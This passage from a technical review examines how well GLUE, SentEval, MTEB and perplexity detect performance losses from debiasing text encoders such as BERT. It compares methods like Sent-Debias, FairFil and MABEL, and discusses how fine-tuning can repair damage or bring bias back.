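GLUE is largely finished as a contest. The best baseline that Wang and colleagues tested in 2018 averaged 70.0 on the test sets. By mid-2019, the leading systems had passed the human reference score of 87.1, and several of GLUE's creators had released a harder successor, SuperGLUE. Developers of new encoders, such as ModernBERT (an updated version of BERT from December 2024), still report GLUE scores, partly because they make comparison with older models easy.

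A crowded leaderboard matters less for a preservation check, which is meant to detect drops in scores rather than new records. The choice of encoders is a bigger limitation. The English encoders tested by Shrestha and Srinivasan and by Lan and colleagues all date from 2018 or 2019, and newer encoders were pretrained differently and usually for much longer. RoBERTa and ALBERT reacted differently from BERT to the same debiasing methods, so there is little reason to assume that BERT's small losses would carry over to newer encoders.

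## How the SentEval check works and where it disagrees with GLUE

GLUE scores an encoder after further training, while SentEval, a toolkit that Facebook researchers released in 2018, scores the vectors as the encoder produces them. Few debiasing papers use SentEval, but He and colleagues ran both checks on the same four debiased versions of BERT and found that a different method looks most harmful under each.

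### One vector per sentence and a simple classifier

Before SentEval, each research group tested sentence vectors with its own code. Conneau and Kiela (2018) point out that many of the datasets are small, so minor differences in set-up could change the results. SentEval fixes the data and the classifier, and the user supplies only a function that takes a batch of sentences and returns one vector for each.

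For a task with two labels, SentEval then fits a logistic regression:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the sentence vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. With BERT-base the classifier has 769 numbers to learn, compared with 110 million in full fine-tuning. It multiplies each of the 768 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, so it can detect information only if it lies along some direction in the vector space. SentEval also penalises large weights, choosing the strength of the penalty on held-out data, and stops training once the validation error no longer falls. Users can add a hidden layer to detect more complicated patterns, but the standard check doesn't have one.

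He and colleagues report these seven tasks:

| Task | What the classifier has to decide | Examples | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 11,000 | All, in ten parts |
| CR | Is a sentence from a product review positive or negative? | 4,000 | All, in ten parts |
| SUBJ | Is the sentence subjective or objective? | 10,000 | All, in ten parts |
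| MPQA | Is a short phrase positive or negative? | 11,000 | All, in ten parts |
| SST-2 | Same question as in GLUE | 70,000 | 1,821 sentences |
| TREC | Which of six kinds of answer does a question ask for, such as a place? | 6,000 | 500 questions |
| MRPC | Same question as in GLUE | 5,700 | 1,725 pairs |

For the first four tasks, SentEval splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. It chooses the penalty by cross-validation within the nine training parts. An MR score is therefore based on about 11,000 predictions, compared with 277 for RTE in GLUE.

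In GLUE's version of MRPC, the words of one sentence can influence how the encoder represents the other. SentEval encodes the two sentences separately, as vectors u and v, so any comparison happens after encoding. The classifier's inputs are u, v, and their elementwise absolute differences |u − v| and products u × v.

### Four debiased encoders under SentEval

He and colleagues used BERT's summary vector from the last layer, without fine-tuning. The last column of the table comes from Conneau and Kiela. It shows what the same kind of classifier achieves when the vector for a sentence is the average of its words' vectors from GloVe, a set of static word vectors from 2014.

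| Task | BERT | Context-Debias | Sent-Debias | FairFil | MABEL | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80.99 | 78.37 | 69.85 | 76.94 | 78.33 | 77.4 |
| CR | 85.67 | 85.22 | 68.96 | 80.34 | 85.83 | 78.7 |
| SUBJ | 95.31 | 94.11 | 89.12 | 92.82 | 93.78 | 91.2 |
| MPQA | 87.40 | 85.99 | 80.78 | 83.54 | 89.13 | 87.7 |
| SST-2 | 86.99 | 84.73 | 81.44 | 81.88 | 85.50 | 80.3 |
| TREC | 84.20 | 85.60 | 60.00 | 79.20 | 85.20 | 83.0 |
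| MRPC | 65.57 | 66.55 | 70.14 | 69.28 | 68.87 | 72.7 |
| Average | 83.73 | 82.94 | 74.33 | 80.57 | 83.81 | 81.6 |

Sent-Debias stands out because its TREC score fell from 84.20 to 60.00, which is 121 more wrong answers on 500 questions. It also lost 16.7 points on CR and 11.1 on MR. Its average is 7 points below GloVe's, even though GloVe doesn't account for word order or context. FairFil's average is about a point below GloVe's.

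MABEL's small gain over BERT depends entirely on MRPC. Without that task, MABEL's average is 0.5 points below BERT's, Context-Debias's is 1.1 below, FairFil's 4.3 and Sent-Debias's 11.7. A version of MABEL trained without word prediction has the highest average, 84.56, even though its language modelling score on StereoSet collapsed. SentEval is therefore no better than GLUE at detecting that kind of damage.

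He et al. describe the scoring of two tasks differently from Conneau and Kiela, mentioning ten-fold cross-validation for SST-2 and a correlation coefficient for MRPC. However, every score on those two tasks corresponds to a whole number of correct answers on the standard test sets, so the scores are almost certainly ordinary accuracies, each from a single run.

### GLUE and SentEval side by side

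The next table shows each method's change from BERT on GLUE and SentEval. The GLUE average for Sent-Debias includes the correction for its QQP scores, which appear to have been transposed.

| Method | GLUE average | SentEval average | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, frozen | MRPC, fine-tuned | MRPC, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-Debias | −2.4 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −2.3 | −7.8 | +1.0 |
| Sent-Debias | −2.0 | −9.4 | −3.2 | −5.6 | −3.7 | +4.6 |
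| FairFil | −0.9 | −3.2 | +0.1 | −5.1 | −4.7 | +3.7 |
| MABEL | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −0.3 | +3.3 |

GLUE and SentEval both show MABEL doing the least harm, but they agree on little else. Context-Debias has the largest loss of the four methods on GLUE and the smallest loss of the three earlier methods on SentEval. A researcher with only the GLUE results would consider Context-Debias and Sent-Debias about equally harmful, but on SentEval, Context-Debias looks nearly harmless and Sent-Debias looks severely damaging.

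Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Six of the eight GLUE tasks in this comparison involve pairs of sentences, and most of Context-Debias's drop came from two of them, MRPC and RTE. Six of the seven SentEval tasks involve single sentences, and five of those are about opinion or sentiment. SentEval may not test whatever Context-Debias damaged.

SST-2 offers the closest comparison between the two checks because both draw on the same film reviews, although they score different sentences. All four methods lost more points with the encoder frozen than with fine-tuning. FairFil is the most striking case because it lost 5.1 points with the encoder frozen and none with fine-tuning.

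He and colleagues also ran a cleaner test outside both benchmarks. They trained models to identify people's professions from a set of about 206,500 short biographies, once with full fine-tuning and once with the encoder frozen. With fine-tuning, Context-Debias lost 0.5 points of accuracy, Sent-Debias 0.6 and FairFil 1.0. With the encoder frozen, they lost 1.4, 4.1 and 4.9 points. The task and data were the same in both settings, so the choice of tasks can't explain the larger losses with the encoder frozen. MABEL was more accurate than BERT in both settings.

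The frozen check is rare partly because some researchers don't regard an untuned encoder as something to test. *FairFil* (2021) gives no task accuracy for pretrained BERT, on the grounds that the model does not correspond to any downstream task.

### BERT's frozen vectors are weak to begin with

That objection has some merit. BERT's developers warned that its summary vector doesn't represent a sentence well before fine-tuning, and the SentEval results support this. BERT averages only 2.2 points more than GloVe on the seven tasks, but on GLUE it scored about 14 points more than a recurrent network without pretraining. SentEval therefore captures only a small part of what BERT gained from pretraining, and a loss of about 2 points would erase its advantage over averaged word vectors.

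BERT had almost nothing to lose on MRPC. About 66.5% of the test pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that always answers "yes" scores 66.5, slightly more than BERT's 65.57. Every debiased model scored higher than BERT, but this is weak evidence that debiasing improved the understanding of paraphrases, because they all still scored below GloVe and lost points on MRPC after fine-tuning. He and colleagues attribute MABEL's gain to its training on pairs where one sentence follows from the other. That may be right for MABEL, but Sent-Debias gained more without such training.

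Results from a larger benchmark suggest that MRPC is so hard for frozen BERT because its vectors are poorly suited to comparing texts. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT on 56 English datasets, averaging the vectors of all its word pieces instead of using the summary vector. BERT scored higher than GloVe on classification, 61.66 to 57.29, but much lower on tasks that compare two texts by the similarity of their vectors. For example, it scored 56.33 to GloVe's 70.92 on deciding whether pairs match. Its overall average was 38.33, below GloVe's 41.97.

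Pooling, the step that turns an encoder's many vectors into one, can matter more than training. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested a recurrent network with random, untrained weights. Using the network's last state as the sentence vector, a classifier identified which of 1,000 words the sentence contained with 43.8% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 88.8% when the vector instead held the largest value in each dimension across all positions. A debiasing method could damage the summary vector while leaving the average of the other vectors almost intact, or the reverse. Scoring the encoder with each vector would show whether a loss is confined to one of them. He and colleagues report scores only for the summary vector.

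### Harder to read is not the same as gone

A SentEval score can drop even if the vectors still contain the information, because it measures only what a logistic regression can extract from them. Conneau and colleagues tested a network trained to reproduce the sentence it had just read, which requires storing the words somehow. With recurrent versions of the network, a classifier identified the right word out of 1,000 only 17.5% to 23.3% of the time, compared with 91.6% for averaged word vectors. The researchers suggest that the network stores words in a form the classifier can't easily read. Their classifier had a hidden layer, which made it more flexible than the one in the usual SentEval check.

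Projection methods show the same distinction with the attribute they are meant to remove. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, explain how LEACE, a successor to INLP, works. It looks for the matrix P that changes the vectors least while removing their correlation with an attribute c:

minimise E‖Px − x‖² subject to Cov(Px, c) = 0

The condition guarantees that no linear classifier can predict c from Px better than a constant guess, but the guarantee doesn't extend to other classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a test in which a classifier recovered a two-way attribute from vectors of 300 numbers with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE and 84.5% after it. The attribute did become harder to extract. Its description length, roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, rose from 136.2 to 190.0. Accuracy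 on the vectors' intended task fell only from 75.8% to 75.7%.

*Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs* (2024) similarly found that Sent-Debias reduced the bias a linear test could detect but did worse than plain BERT on a nonlinear test. If gender information can survive in a form that linear classifiers miss, information about question types or sentiment can too.

Some of Sent-Debias's large loss on SentEval may come from rescaling the vectors. Liang and colleagues normalised the vectors of fine-tuned BERT before debiasing them. If the SentEval run also shrank every vector to length 1, the classifier would have needed much larger weights to make the same predictions. SentEval penalises large weights, so the score could have fallen without any loss of information. This is speculation, but 24 points on TREC is a large drop for a method that removes only the leading gender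 directions, and the same method lowered the score by only 4.1 points on the frozen biographies.

SentEval's hidden-layer option can help test, with little extra compute, whether information a debiased encoder seems to have lost is still in its vectors. With GloVe, adding the hidden layer raised the TREC score from 83.0 to 85.2 and the MR score from 77.4 to 77.7. If a debiased encoder's scores rose far more than that, much of the seemingly lost information must still be in the vectors. A smaller rise wouldn't show that the information is gone, because a small network may also fail to find it.

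The distinction matters less to someone who plans to use the vectors as they are. If a search engine or a simple classifier can't extract the information from them, the encoder has become less useful to that person, wherever the information is.

### Probing tasks that could locate a loss

A lower TREC score shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the problem. SentEval also includes ten probing tasks, written by Conneau and colleagues, that could help narrow it down. Each task involves predicting one simple property of a sentence, and has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, divided equally among the labels.

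- Two tasks concern the surface of the sentence: how long it is, and which of 1,000 words it contains.
- Three concern its structure: whether two neighbouring words have changed places, how deep its grammatical tree is, and which sequence of phrases makes up its top level.
- Five depend more on meaning: the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, the same for the object, whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original one, and whether two clauses have changed places.

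If a debiased encoder did worse at identifying words but as well as before on tense and word order, that would point to lost vocabulary, perhaps words close to the ones the method targeted. If it did worse at detecting swapped words but not at identifying words, the damage would be to syntax.

The probing tasks also help interpret the transfer tasks. Across more than 40 kinds of sentence vectors, the score for identifying which words a sentence contains correlated positively with the score on every transfer task. Much of SentEval therefore seems to reward this ability, and an encoder might keep a good average after losing a fair amount of grammar. TREC correlated with more of the probing tasks than any other transfer task, so Sent-Debias's collapse on TREC might reflect a broad loss, but none of the vectors behind these correlations came from BERT.

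Papers on social bias don't seem to have used the probing tasks. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) comes closest, but it deals with dataset shortcuts, such as guessing "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "not", rather than social bias. Mendelson and Belinkov applied nine of the ten tasks to eight debiased versions of BERT trained on MNLI, leaving out word identification because it took too long. They measured accuracy and compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels without the vectors divided by the number needed with them. A compression of 1 means the vectors don't help.

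On average, debiasing didn't reduce compression on any of the nine tasks, and most differences were within the noise. Compression for the tense of the main verb was 2.38 without debiasing and 2.52 with it. Fine-tuning had a far larger effect. On the swapped-words task, compression fell from 2.41 in pretrained BERT to 1.61 after ordinary training on MNLI, and the debiased models averaged 1.67. Debiased models should therefore be compared with a model fine-tuned the same way but without debiasing, so that the effects of fine-tuning aren't attributed to debiasing.

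### MTEB and the slow move away from SentEval

Muennighoff and colleagues argue that SentEval had become inadequate by 2022 because it has no tasks such as search or clustering, which compare vectors directly without a classifier, and doesn't easily support newer kinds of encoder. Their replacement, MTEB (Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), began with 58 datasets covering eight types of task. Its classification tasks, like SentEval's, train a logistic regression on frozen vectors. Its search tasks rank documents by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the query's, and its clustering tasks group the vectors and compare the groups with known labels.

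MTEB is now the usual reference for sentence vectors, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls it the de facto leaderboard. The current English version has 41 datasets of seven types, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026). *MMTEB* (2025) expanded the collection to more than 500 tasks in over 1,000 languages.

MTEB's direct comparisons of embeddings would make it a stricter preservation check than SentEval. A classifier can learn to give more weight to whatever useful directions remain after debiasing, but cosine similarity has no trained weights, so any distortion of the vectors directly affects the score.

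Debiasing research has been slow to take it up, even for models built to produce sentence vectors:

- *From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) debiases recent embedding models, including one with 7 billion weights, but checks them on STS-B, MRPC and MNLI.
- *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding* (2024) uses GLUE, along with a search dataset that measures bias.
- *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) reports measures specific to recruitment.
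- *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) fine-tunes on SST-2 alone. It finds almost identical accuracy before and after debiasing, over ten runs, and concludes that debiasing does not degrade performance at all. That goes too far, since fine-tuned SST-2 is the very test on which FairFil's 5-point frozen loss vanished.

*On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (2024) found that models ranked higher on MTEB tended to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.77. Developers who choose a model by its MTEB rank will therefore tend to pick a more biased one, so they have a practical reason to combine the two kinds of testing and check how well the model keeps its rank after debiasing.

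Fan and colleagues come closest to answering that, although they removed traces of a text's source, not social bias. They fitted LEACE on one collection, such as summaries of US Supreme Court cases from two publishers, and applied the resulting projection to two encoders on MTEB's legal search, news search and sentence similarity tasks. Scores stayed about the same, and on one legal search task rose from 0.197 to 0.218. When they instead removed directions found by principal component analysis, MTEB scores fell sharply. Sent-Debias also uses principal component analysis to find its directions, though from sentences that differ only in their group words. LEACE might do less damage than principal component analysis when removing social bias too, but gender is closely related to what many texts are about, such as families and jobs, so removing it could lower scores more than removing a publisher's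 house style.

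## What full fine-tuning repairs and what it hides

On SST-2, all four debiased encoders in the comparison by He and colleagues lost less performance after full fine-tuning than with their weights frozen. Fine-tuning can have this effect because it trains the encoder as well as the classifier. A stable GLUE score could therefore mean either that debiasing did little damage or that fine-tuning repaired it. Developers who plan to fine-tune on plenty of labelled data may not care which is true, but it matters more to those who have few labelled examples or who want to use the model's vectors or word predictions without further training.

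### How task training gets around debiasing

Let x be the vector that the encoder outputs for a sentence, U the weights of the new output layer, p the probabilities that the model gives to the labels, and y the correct answer, written as 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. With the standard classification loss, the gradient with respect to x is

g = Uᵀ(p − y)

Backpropagation computes gradients layer by layer, carrying g back through the whole encoder, and every weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error. If debiasing has pushed together the vectors of two groups of sentences that a task labels differently, the model will misclassify many of them, and the resulting gradients will move the two groups apart again. How far apart they can move depends on where the debiasing step is applied.

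Methods such as CDA, Context-Debias and GRADIEND edit a model's weights, and full fine-tuning can change those weights again. If reversing part of the edit lowers the task loss, fine-tuning will reverse it. But fine-tuning can repair only what its training data covers. Training on film reviews, for example, can restore an encoder's association between "tedious" and negative sentiment, but it won't restore lost information about legal vocabulary.

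A projection that stays in place after the encoder is harder to get around, because the classifier never receives the removed directions. The gradient g is also projected before it reaches x, becoming Pg, where P = I − VVᵀ. Training can still get around it. Suppose sentiment lies along the gender direction, v = (1, 0), with a positive review at (5, 0) and a negative one at (−5, 0). Projection moves both to (0, 0), so a classifier trained on frozen vectors cannot tell them apart.

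In full fine-tuning, the encoder trains too. Suppose the classifier's weights for "positive" start at u = (0.3, 0.2). Both reviews get a probability of 0.5. For the glowing review, the gradient is (0.5 − 1) × u = (−0.15, −0.10), which projection reduces to (0, −0.10). Training moves against the gradient, so the glowing review's second number goes up. The gradient for the scathing review has the opposite sign, so its second number goes down. After enough updates, the two reviews might lie at (5, 3) and (−5, −3). Projection turns these into (0, 3) and (0, −3), which the classifier can tell apart.

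This works because the projection acts only on the final vector. The layers below it still distinguish the two reviews, so fine-tuning only has to move the distinction to a direction that the projection doesn't remove. When Meade and colleagues applied INLP to BERT, they trained 80 classifiers, each of which removes at least one of the 768 dimensions, yet the average score on the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI rose slightly. This is consistent with fine-tuning moving information to the remaining dimensions, though the removed dimensions may have been redundant.

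Gradients also pass through FairFil's fixed filter, so the encoder can learn to produce vectors that the filter maps to different outputs. The encoder can't convey a distinction that no input to the filter would produce in its output, and it will learn slowly wherever the filter's output barely changes with its input. The filter doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle in practice, since FairFil's 5-point loss on SST-2 with a frozen encoder disappeared after fine-tuning.

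Liang and colleagues fine-tuned first and projected afterwards, which prevents this workaround. When a paper reports only "GLUE after debiasing", either order is possible.

### Relearning as a conjecture

Meade and colleagues hypothesize that their GLUE scores stayed stable because debiasing didn't critically damage the representations, and because fine-tuning helps a model relearn essential information even if debiasing removed it. They didn't run an experiment to separate the two explanations.

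If debiasing did little damage, the debiased model should match the base model from the start, including with frozen weights and after training on only a few hundred labelled examples. If fine-tuning repairs real damage, the debiased model should start behind and catch up as the training data grows. The frozen-encoder results for FairFil and Sent-Debias suggest that fine-tuning repairs damage, but a learning curve would be more direct evidence. The GLUE comparisons discussed so far include only scores from the end of training.

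A randomly initialised network of the same size is also a useful comparison, because whatever it learns must come from the task data. *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models* (2021) uses one to study why BERT can do well on classification even when its fine-tuning and test data are scrambled English. Either BERT's pretrained knowledge transfers, or the model relearns what each token means. On sequence labelling, where the model labels every word, random and pretrained networks scored about the same on scrambled data, so pretraining had contributed almost nothing. A debiasing study could compare the base model, the debiased model and a randomly initialised one in the same way.

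The answer probably differs by task. *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (2021) reports scores on a synthetic GLUE in which a fixed mapping replaces every token with another. Pretrained models still beat models trained from scratch on six tasks, so the pretrained weights hold something useful beyond the meanings of particular words. On SST-2 the pretrained models did worse than those trained from scratch, and on CoLA every model failed to learn. SST-2 may therefore have enough data to teach word meanings from scratch, while CoLA's 8,500 sentences are too few to replace what pretraining supplied. If so, fine-tuning would tend to hide damage on SST-2 that would show up on CoLA. Dropout's repeated losses on CoLA are consistent with this.

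### How much of a GLUE score needs no pretraining

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured this on ordinary GLUE data. They fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks, once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones. Both setups used the recipe of Devlin and colleagues, with 32 examples per update and three passes over the data.

| Task | Random weights | Pretrained weights | Gap |
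|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 11.5 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 64.6 | 11.9 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 68.3 | 82.3 | 14.0 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 63.2 | 78.6 | 15.4 |
| MNLI | 61.0 | 78.6 | 17.6 |
| QNLI | 49.5 | 84.4 | 34.9 |
| STS-B | 2.9 | 82.7 | 79.8 |

The random network learned something on only two of the seven tasks, SST-2 and MNLI. Its F1 on QQP was 0, meaning it never labeled a pair of questions as duplicates. On MRPC it matched the score of a model that always answers "yes", and on RTE and QNLI it did about as well as guessing.

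These baselines are probably too low. QQP has 364,000 training examples, and a network that gives the same answer to all of them has most likely failed to train, perhaps because the training settings were designed for pretrained weights. *Do we need Label Regularization to Fine-tune Pre-trained Language Models?* (2022) also uses settings meant for pretrained models to train a randomly initialised network on GLUE, but it repeats the training with five random seeds, which makes a single failed run easier to recognise. A fair baseline would need its own learning rate and more passes over the data.

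Even a rough floor helps to put a loss in proportion. If B is the base model's score, D the debiased model's and R the random network's, the share of pretraining's benefit that the debiased model has lost is

(B − D) / (B − R)

In the comparison by He and colleagues, Sent-Debias lowered the SST-2 score from 92.3 to 89.1. The random network's score, R, is 80.5 on this task, so Sent-Debias removed 3.2 of the 11.8 points of benefit, or 27%. Context-Debias lowered the RTE score from 65.0 to 57.0, and R is 52.7 there, so it removed 65% of the benefit. These percentages are approximate because the scores come from different papers, and they would be larger if the random network were better trained.

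The floor also shows a case where fine-tuning clearly didn't repair the damage. Kaneko and Bollegala found that Context-Debias lowered the scores of RoBERTa and ALBERT by about 12 points on average. The next table compares their scores on each task with those of the random BERT. The MRPC column in Kaneko and Bollegala's paper appears to give F1, so the table uses F1 for all models.

| Task | RoBERTa | After debiasing | ALBERT | After debiasing | BERT, random weights |
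|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 78.1 | 92.2 | 78.1 | 80.5 |
| MRPC (F1) | 91.2 | 81.6 | 89.9 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| RTE | 71.8 | 53.8 | 70.0 | 54.9 | 52.7 |
| STS-B | 89.8 | 73.7 | 87.7 | 67.5 | 2.9 |

On SST-2, MRPC and RTE, both debiased encoders did about as well as a network that had never been pretrained, or slightly worse. Only STS-B suggests that some of the pretraining survived. SST-2 gives the clearest evidence that fine-tuning may not restore what was lost even when there is plenty of data, because the encoders got over 4,000 updates per pass through its training set and still ended 14 to 16 points short. A stable GLUE average for BERT is therefore somewhat informative, since this kind of damage would have lowered it.

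### Language modelling scores before fine-tuning

Language modelling scores show the model before any task training has had a chance to repair it. Meade and colleagues measured perplexity on a tenth of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | context))

A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. BERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, so its scores are a variant called pseudo-perplexity and aren't comparable with GPT-2's.

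| Model | Perplexity | Change | Change in GLUE | Change in GLUE without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.47 | | | |
| + CDA | 4.10 | −8% | −0.22 | +0.45 |
| + Dropout | 4.20 | −6% | −1.46 | −0.83 |
| + INLP | 6.15 | +38% | −0.99 | +0.24 |
| + SentenceDebias | 4.48 | 0% | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 30.2 | | | |
| + CDA | 35.3 | +17% | +1.20 | +1.47 |
| + Dropout | 37.4 | +24% | +0.15 | +0.17 |
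| + INLP | 42.5 | +41% | +0.05 | +0.29 |
| + SentenceDebias | 65.5 | +117% | −0.38 | +0.16 |

All four methods made GPT-2 worse at predicting text but slightly raised its average score on the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI. SentenceDebias caused the largest decline in prediction, lowering the typical probability that GPT-2 gave to the correct next word from about 3.3% to 1.5%.

Dropout on BERT showed the opposite pattern. Perplexity improved, but the GLUE loss was the largest of the four. Measuring perplexity alone would not have revealed that damage, so it can't simply replace GLUE.

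Part of the gap between the two kinds of score is an artefact, because the old word-prediction layer may no longer fit the debiased vectors. Without its word-prediction term, for example, MABEL's language modelling score collapsed, but its encoder was fine. With the weights frozen, it identified professions from biographies with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for plain BERT. FairFil scored 74.7% on that test, so debiasing did some damage, but far less than the fall in its language modelling score from 84.17 to 44.85 suggests.

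The same caution applies to GPT-2 with SentenceDebias, which subtracts the gender directions from the last layer's vectors just before word prediction. Researchers could separate the two effects by freezing the debiased encoder, training a new word-prediction layer on ordinary text, and measuring perplexity again. If perplexity stayed high with the new layer, the vectors had probably lost information that word prediction needs; otherwise, the old layer caused the problem.

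### GRADIEND's comparison across seven models

In a paper revised in 2026, Drechsel and Herbold ran the widest of these comparisons. They applied up to seven earlier methods, their own GRADIEND and several combinations to seven models: BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two LLaMA models with 3 billion weights. For each, they report StereoSet's language modelling score and the GLUE and SuperGLUE scores. They conclude that language modelling generally declines under debiasing, while GLUE and SuperGLUE scores often remain stable.

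The table shows some of their average changes. The averages for CDA and dropout cover only the five models other than LLaMA. RLACE, like LEACE, is a successor to INLP.

| Method | Target | Language modelling score | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | Gender | +0.23 | +0.45 | +1.37 |
| INLP | Gender | +0.10 | +0.13 | −0.82 |
| SentDebias | Gender | −0.52 | −0.44 | −0.08 |
| GRADIEND | Gender | −0.73 | 0.00 | −0.63 |
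| RLACE | Gender | −2.19 | −0.06 | −1.85 |
| Dropout | None | −2.11 | −3.09 | −0.42 |
| GRADIEND | Race (Asian/White) | −5.45 | −2.76 | −2.39 |
| GRADIEND | Race (Asian/Black) | −8.14 | −2.79 | −3.40 |

Their summary is right about the direction, since the language modelling score fell in 28 of the 32 results in their main comparison. RLACE is a clear example of a loss that GLUE doesn't show. But the difference in the size of the changes is less dramatic. They couldn't test Self-Debias on GLUE, and among the other 29 results, the GLUE average moved by less than a point in 21 and the language modelling score in 17.

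GRADIEND's race edits produced the two largest falls in language modelling among those 29. Both falls also appeared on GLUE, but were only a third to a half as large. These averages cover seven very different models, so a few models may account for most of a drop. Dropout is again the exception, losing more on GLUE than on language modelling, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning doesn't repair the damage extra dropout does to BERT.

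### Can small tasks limit the repair?

If more task training repairs more damage, a check should use tasks with little training data. Kaneko and Bollegala chose SST-2, MRPC, STS-B, RTE and WNLI for this reason. Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) use the same five tasks in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, crediting Kaneko and Bollegala and giving the same reason. They adapted Context-Debias to weaken associations between names and traits such as coldness or incompetence, and report that downstream performance didn't suffer.

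The reasoning is sound, but the selection of tasks doesn't follow it. SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples, roughly five times as many as the other four tasks combined, and even a random network reaches 80% on it. CoLA, with 8,500 examples, would have suited the purpose much better, but Kaneko and Bollegala left it out. It is also the task on which dropout most visibly damaged BERT. WNLI is small enough but almost uninformative, for the reasons given earlier, so only MRPC, STS-B and RTE are useful among the five.

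Results on small tasks don't always agree between papers either. Kaneko and Bollegala found that Context-Debias lowered BERT's score by 0.6 points on RTE and 1.1 on MRPC. He and colleagues tested Kaneko and Bollegala's released model and found losses of 8.0 points on RTE and 4.4 on MRPC, measured by F1. The debiased scores were fairly close in the two papers, at 60.0 and 57.0 on RTE and 85.6 and 85.1 on MRPC. Most of the disagreement comes from plain BERT's higher scores in the later paper.

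Small development sets also add noise. A better design would keep the test set large and shrink only the training data, for example by fine-tuning on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 MNLI examples and scoring each version on all 19,647 development examples. This would limit relearning without basing scores on only a few hundred answers, and researchers could use the resulting learning curve to test Meade and colleagues' conjecture.

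### Fine-tuning can bring the bias back

The gradient depends only on the model's error in predicting the labels. If a stereotype helps predict them, training will strengthen it like any other useful cue, and training can get around a projection or filter to do so, as it can for other cues.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested whether this happens. They applied Context-Debias, CDA and dropout to seven encoders from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, and measured bias in two ways. Before task training, they checked whether the encoders preferred stereotypical sentences to anti-stereotypical ones. After it, they used three tests of the fine-tuned models:

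- For occupation prediction from biographies, they compared how often the model was right about men and about women.
- For sentence similarity, they compared the ratings of pairs such as "A man is walking" and "A nurse is walking" with those of the same pairs about a woman.
- For inference, they checked whether the model treated "The accountant ate a bagel" as neutral towards both "The man ate a bagel" and "The woman ate a bagel".

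The scores before and after fine-tuning were only weakly correlated, and the debiased encoders gradually relearned social biases during training. Kaneko and colleagues trace these biases to the training texts, which contain unfair associations, and to the labels, which can reflect biased judgements by the people who assigned them.

The similarity models were trained on STS-B and the inference models on MNLI. Both are GLUE tasks, so running the GLUE check can bring back some of the bias that debiasing removed. When a paper reports a StereoSet score beside a GLUE average, the two results come from different models. The StereoSet score is measured on the encoder before fine-tuning, and the GLUE average on eight or nine fine-tuned copies. A result of "less bias, same GLUE" therefore doesn't establish that any single model has both properties.

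The remedy is to measure accuracy and bias on the same fine-tuned copy, as He and colleagues did with biographies. Before fine-tuning, Sent-Debias had looked effective. It lowered BERT's score from 57.25 to 52.29 on CrowS-Pairs, a test that compares stereotypical sentences with minimally different ones, where 50 is ideal. After fine-tuning, the model was 1.18 points more accurate on men's biographies than on women's, close to plain BERT's gap of 1.19, and its overall accuracy was 0.6 points lower than BERT's. MABEL did better, with a gap of 0.60 and slightly higher accuracy than BERT. But within each profession, the typical gap between men and women was 0.132 for MABEL and 0.144 for BERT, so most of the difference remained.

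## Choosing the model to compare against and tuning both fairly

Most of the comparisons so far use the original pretrained model as the baseline. That is reasonable for a projection, which leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. Methods that retrain the encoder change at least two things at once, because they add new training text as well as a debiasing step, and the new text alone can raise or lower a GLUE score. The fine-tuning recipe can also favour one model over the other.

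### Extra training and the matched control

Meade and colleagues gave their CDA and dropout models extra training on Wikipedia, about a million sequences each. They suspect this training is why BERT's perplexity improved (from 4.47 to 4.10 with CDA), and they may well be right, but the test text also came from Wikipedia. On StereoSet, where crowd workers wrote the sentences, CDA lowered the language modelling score from 84.2 to 83.1.

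A matched control is a model that gets the same extra training as the debiased one, without the debiasing step. Let B be the base model's score, C the control's and D the debiased model's. Then

D − B = (C − B) + (D − C)

The first bracket is the effect of the extra training and the second is the effect of debiasing. A before-and-after comparison gives only their sum, so a gain from more training can cancel a loss from debiasing. Meade and colleagues did not control for the extra training. They could have done so for both methods with one more model, BERT trained for 2,000 steps on ordinary Wikipedia text with its usual dropout.

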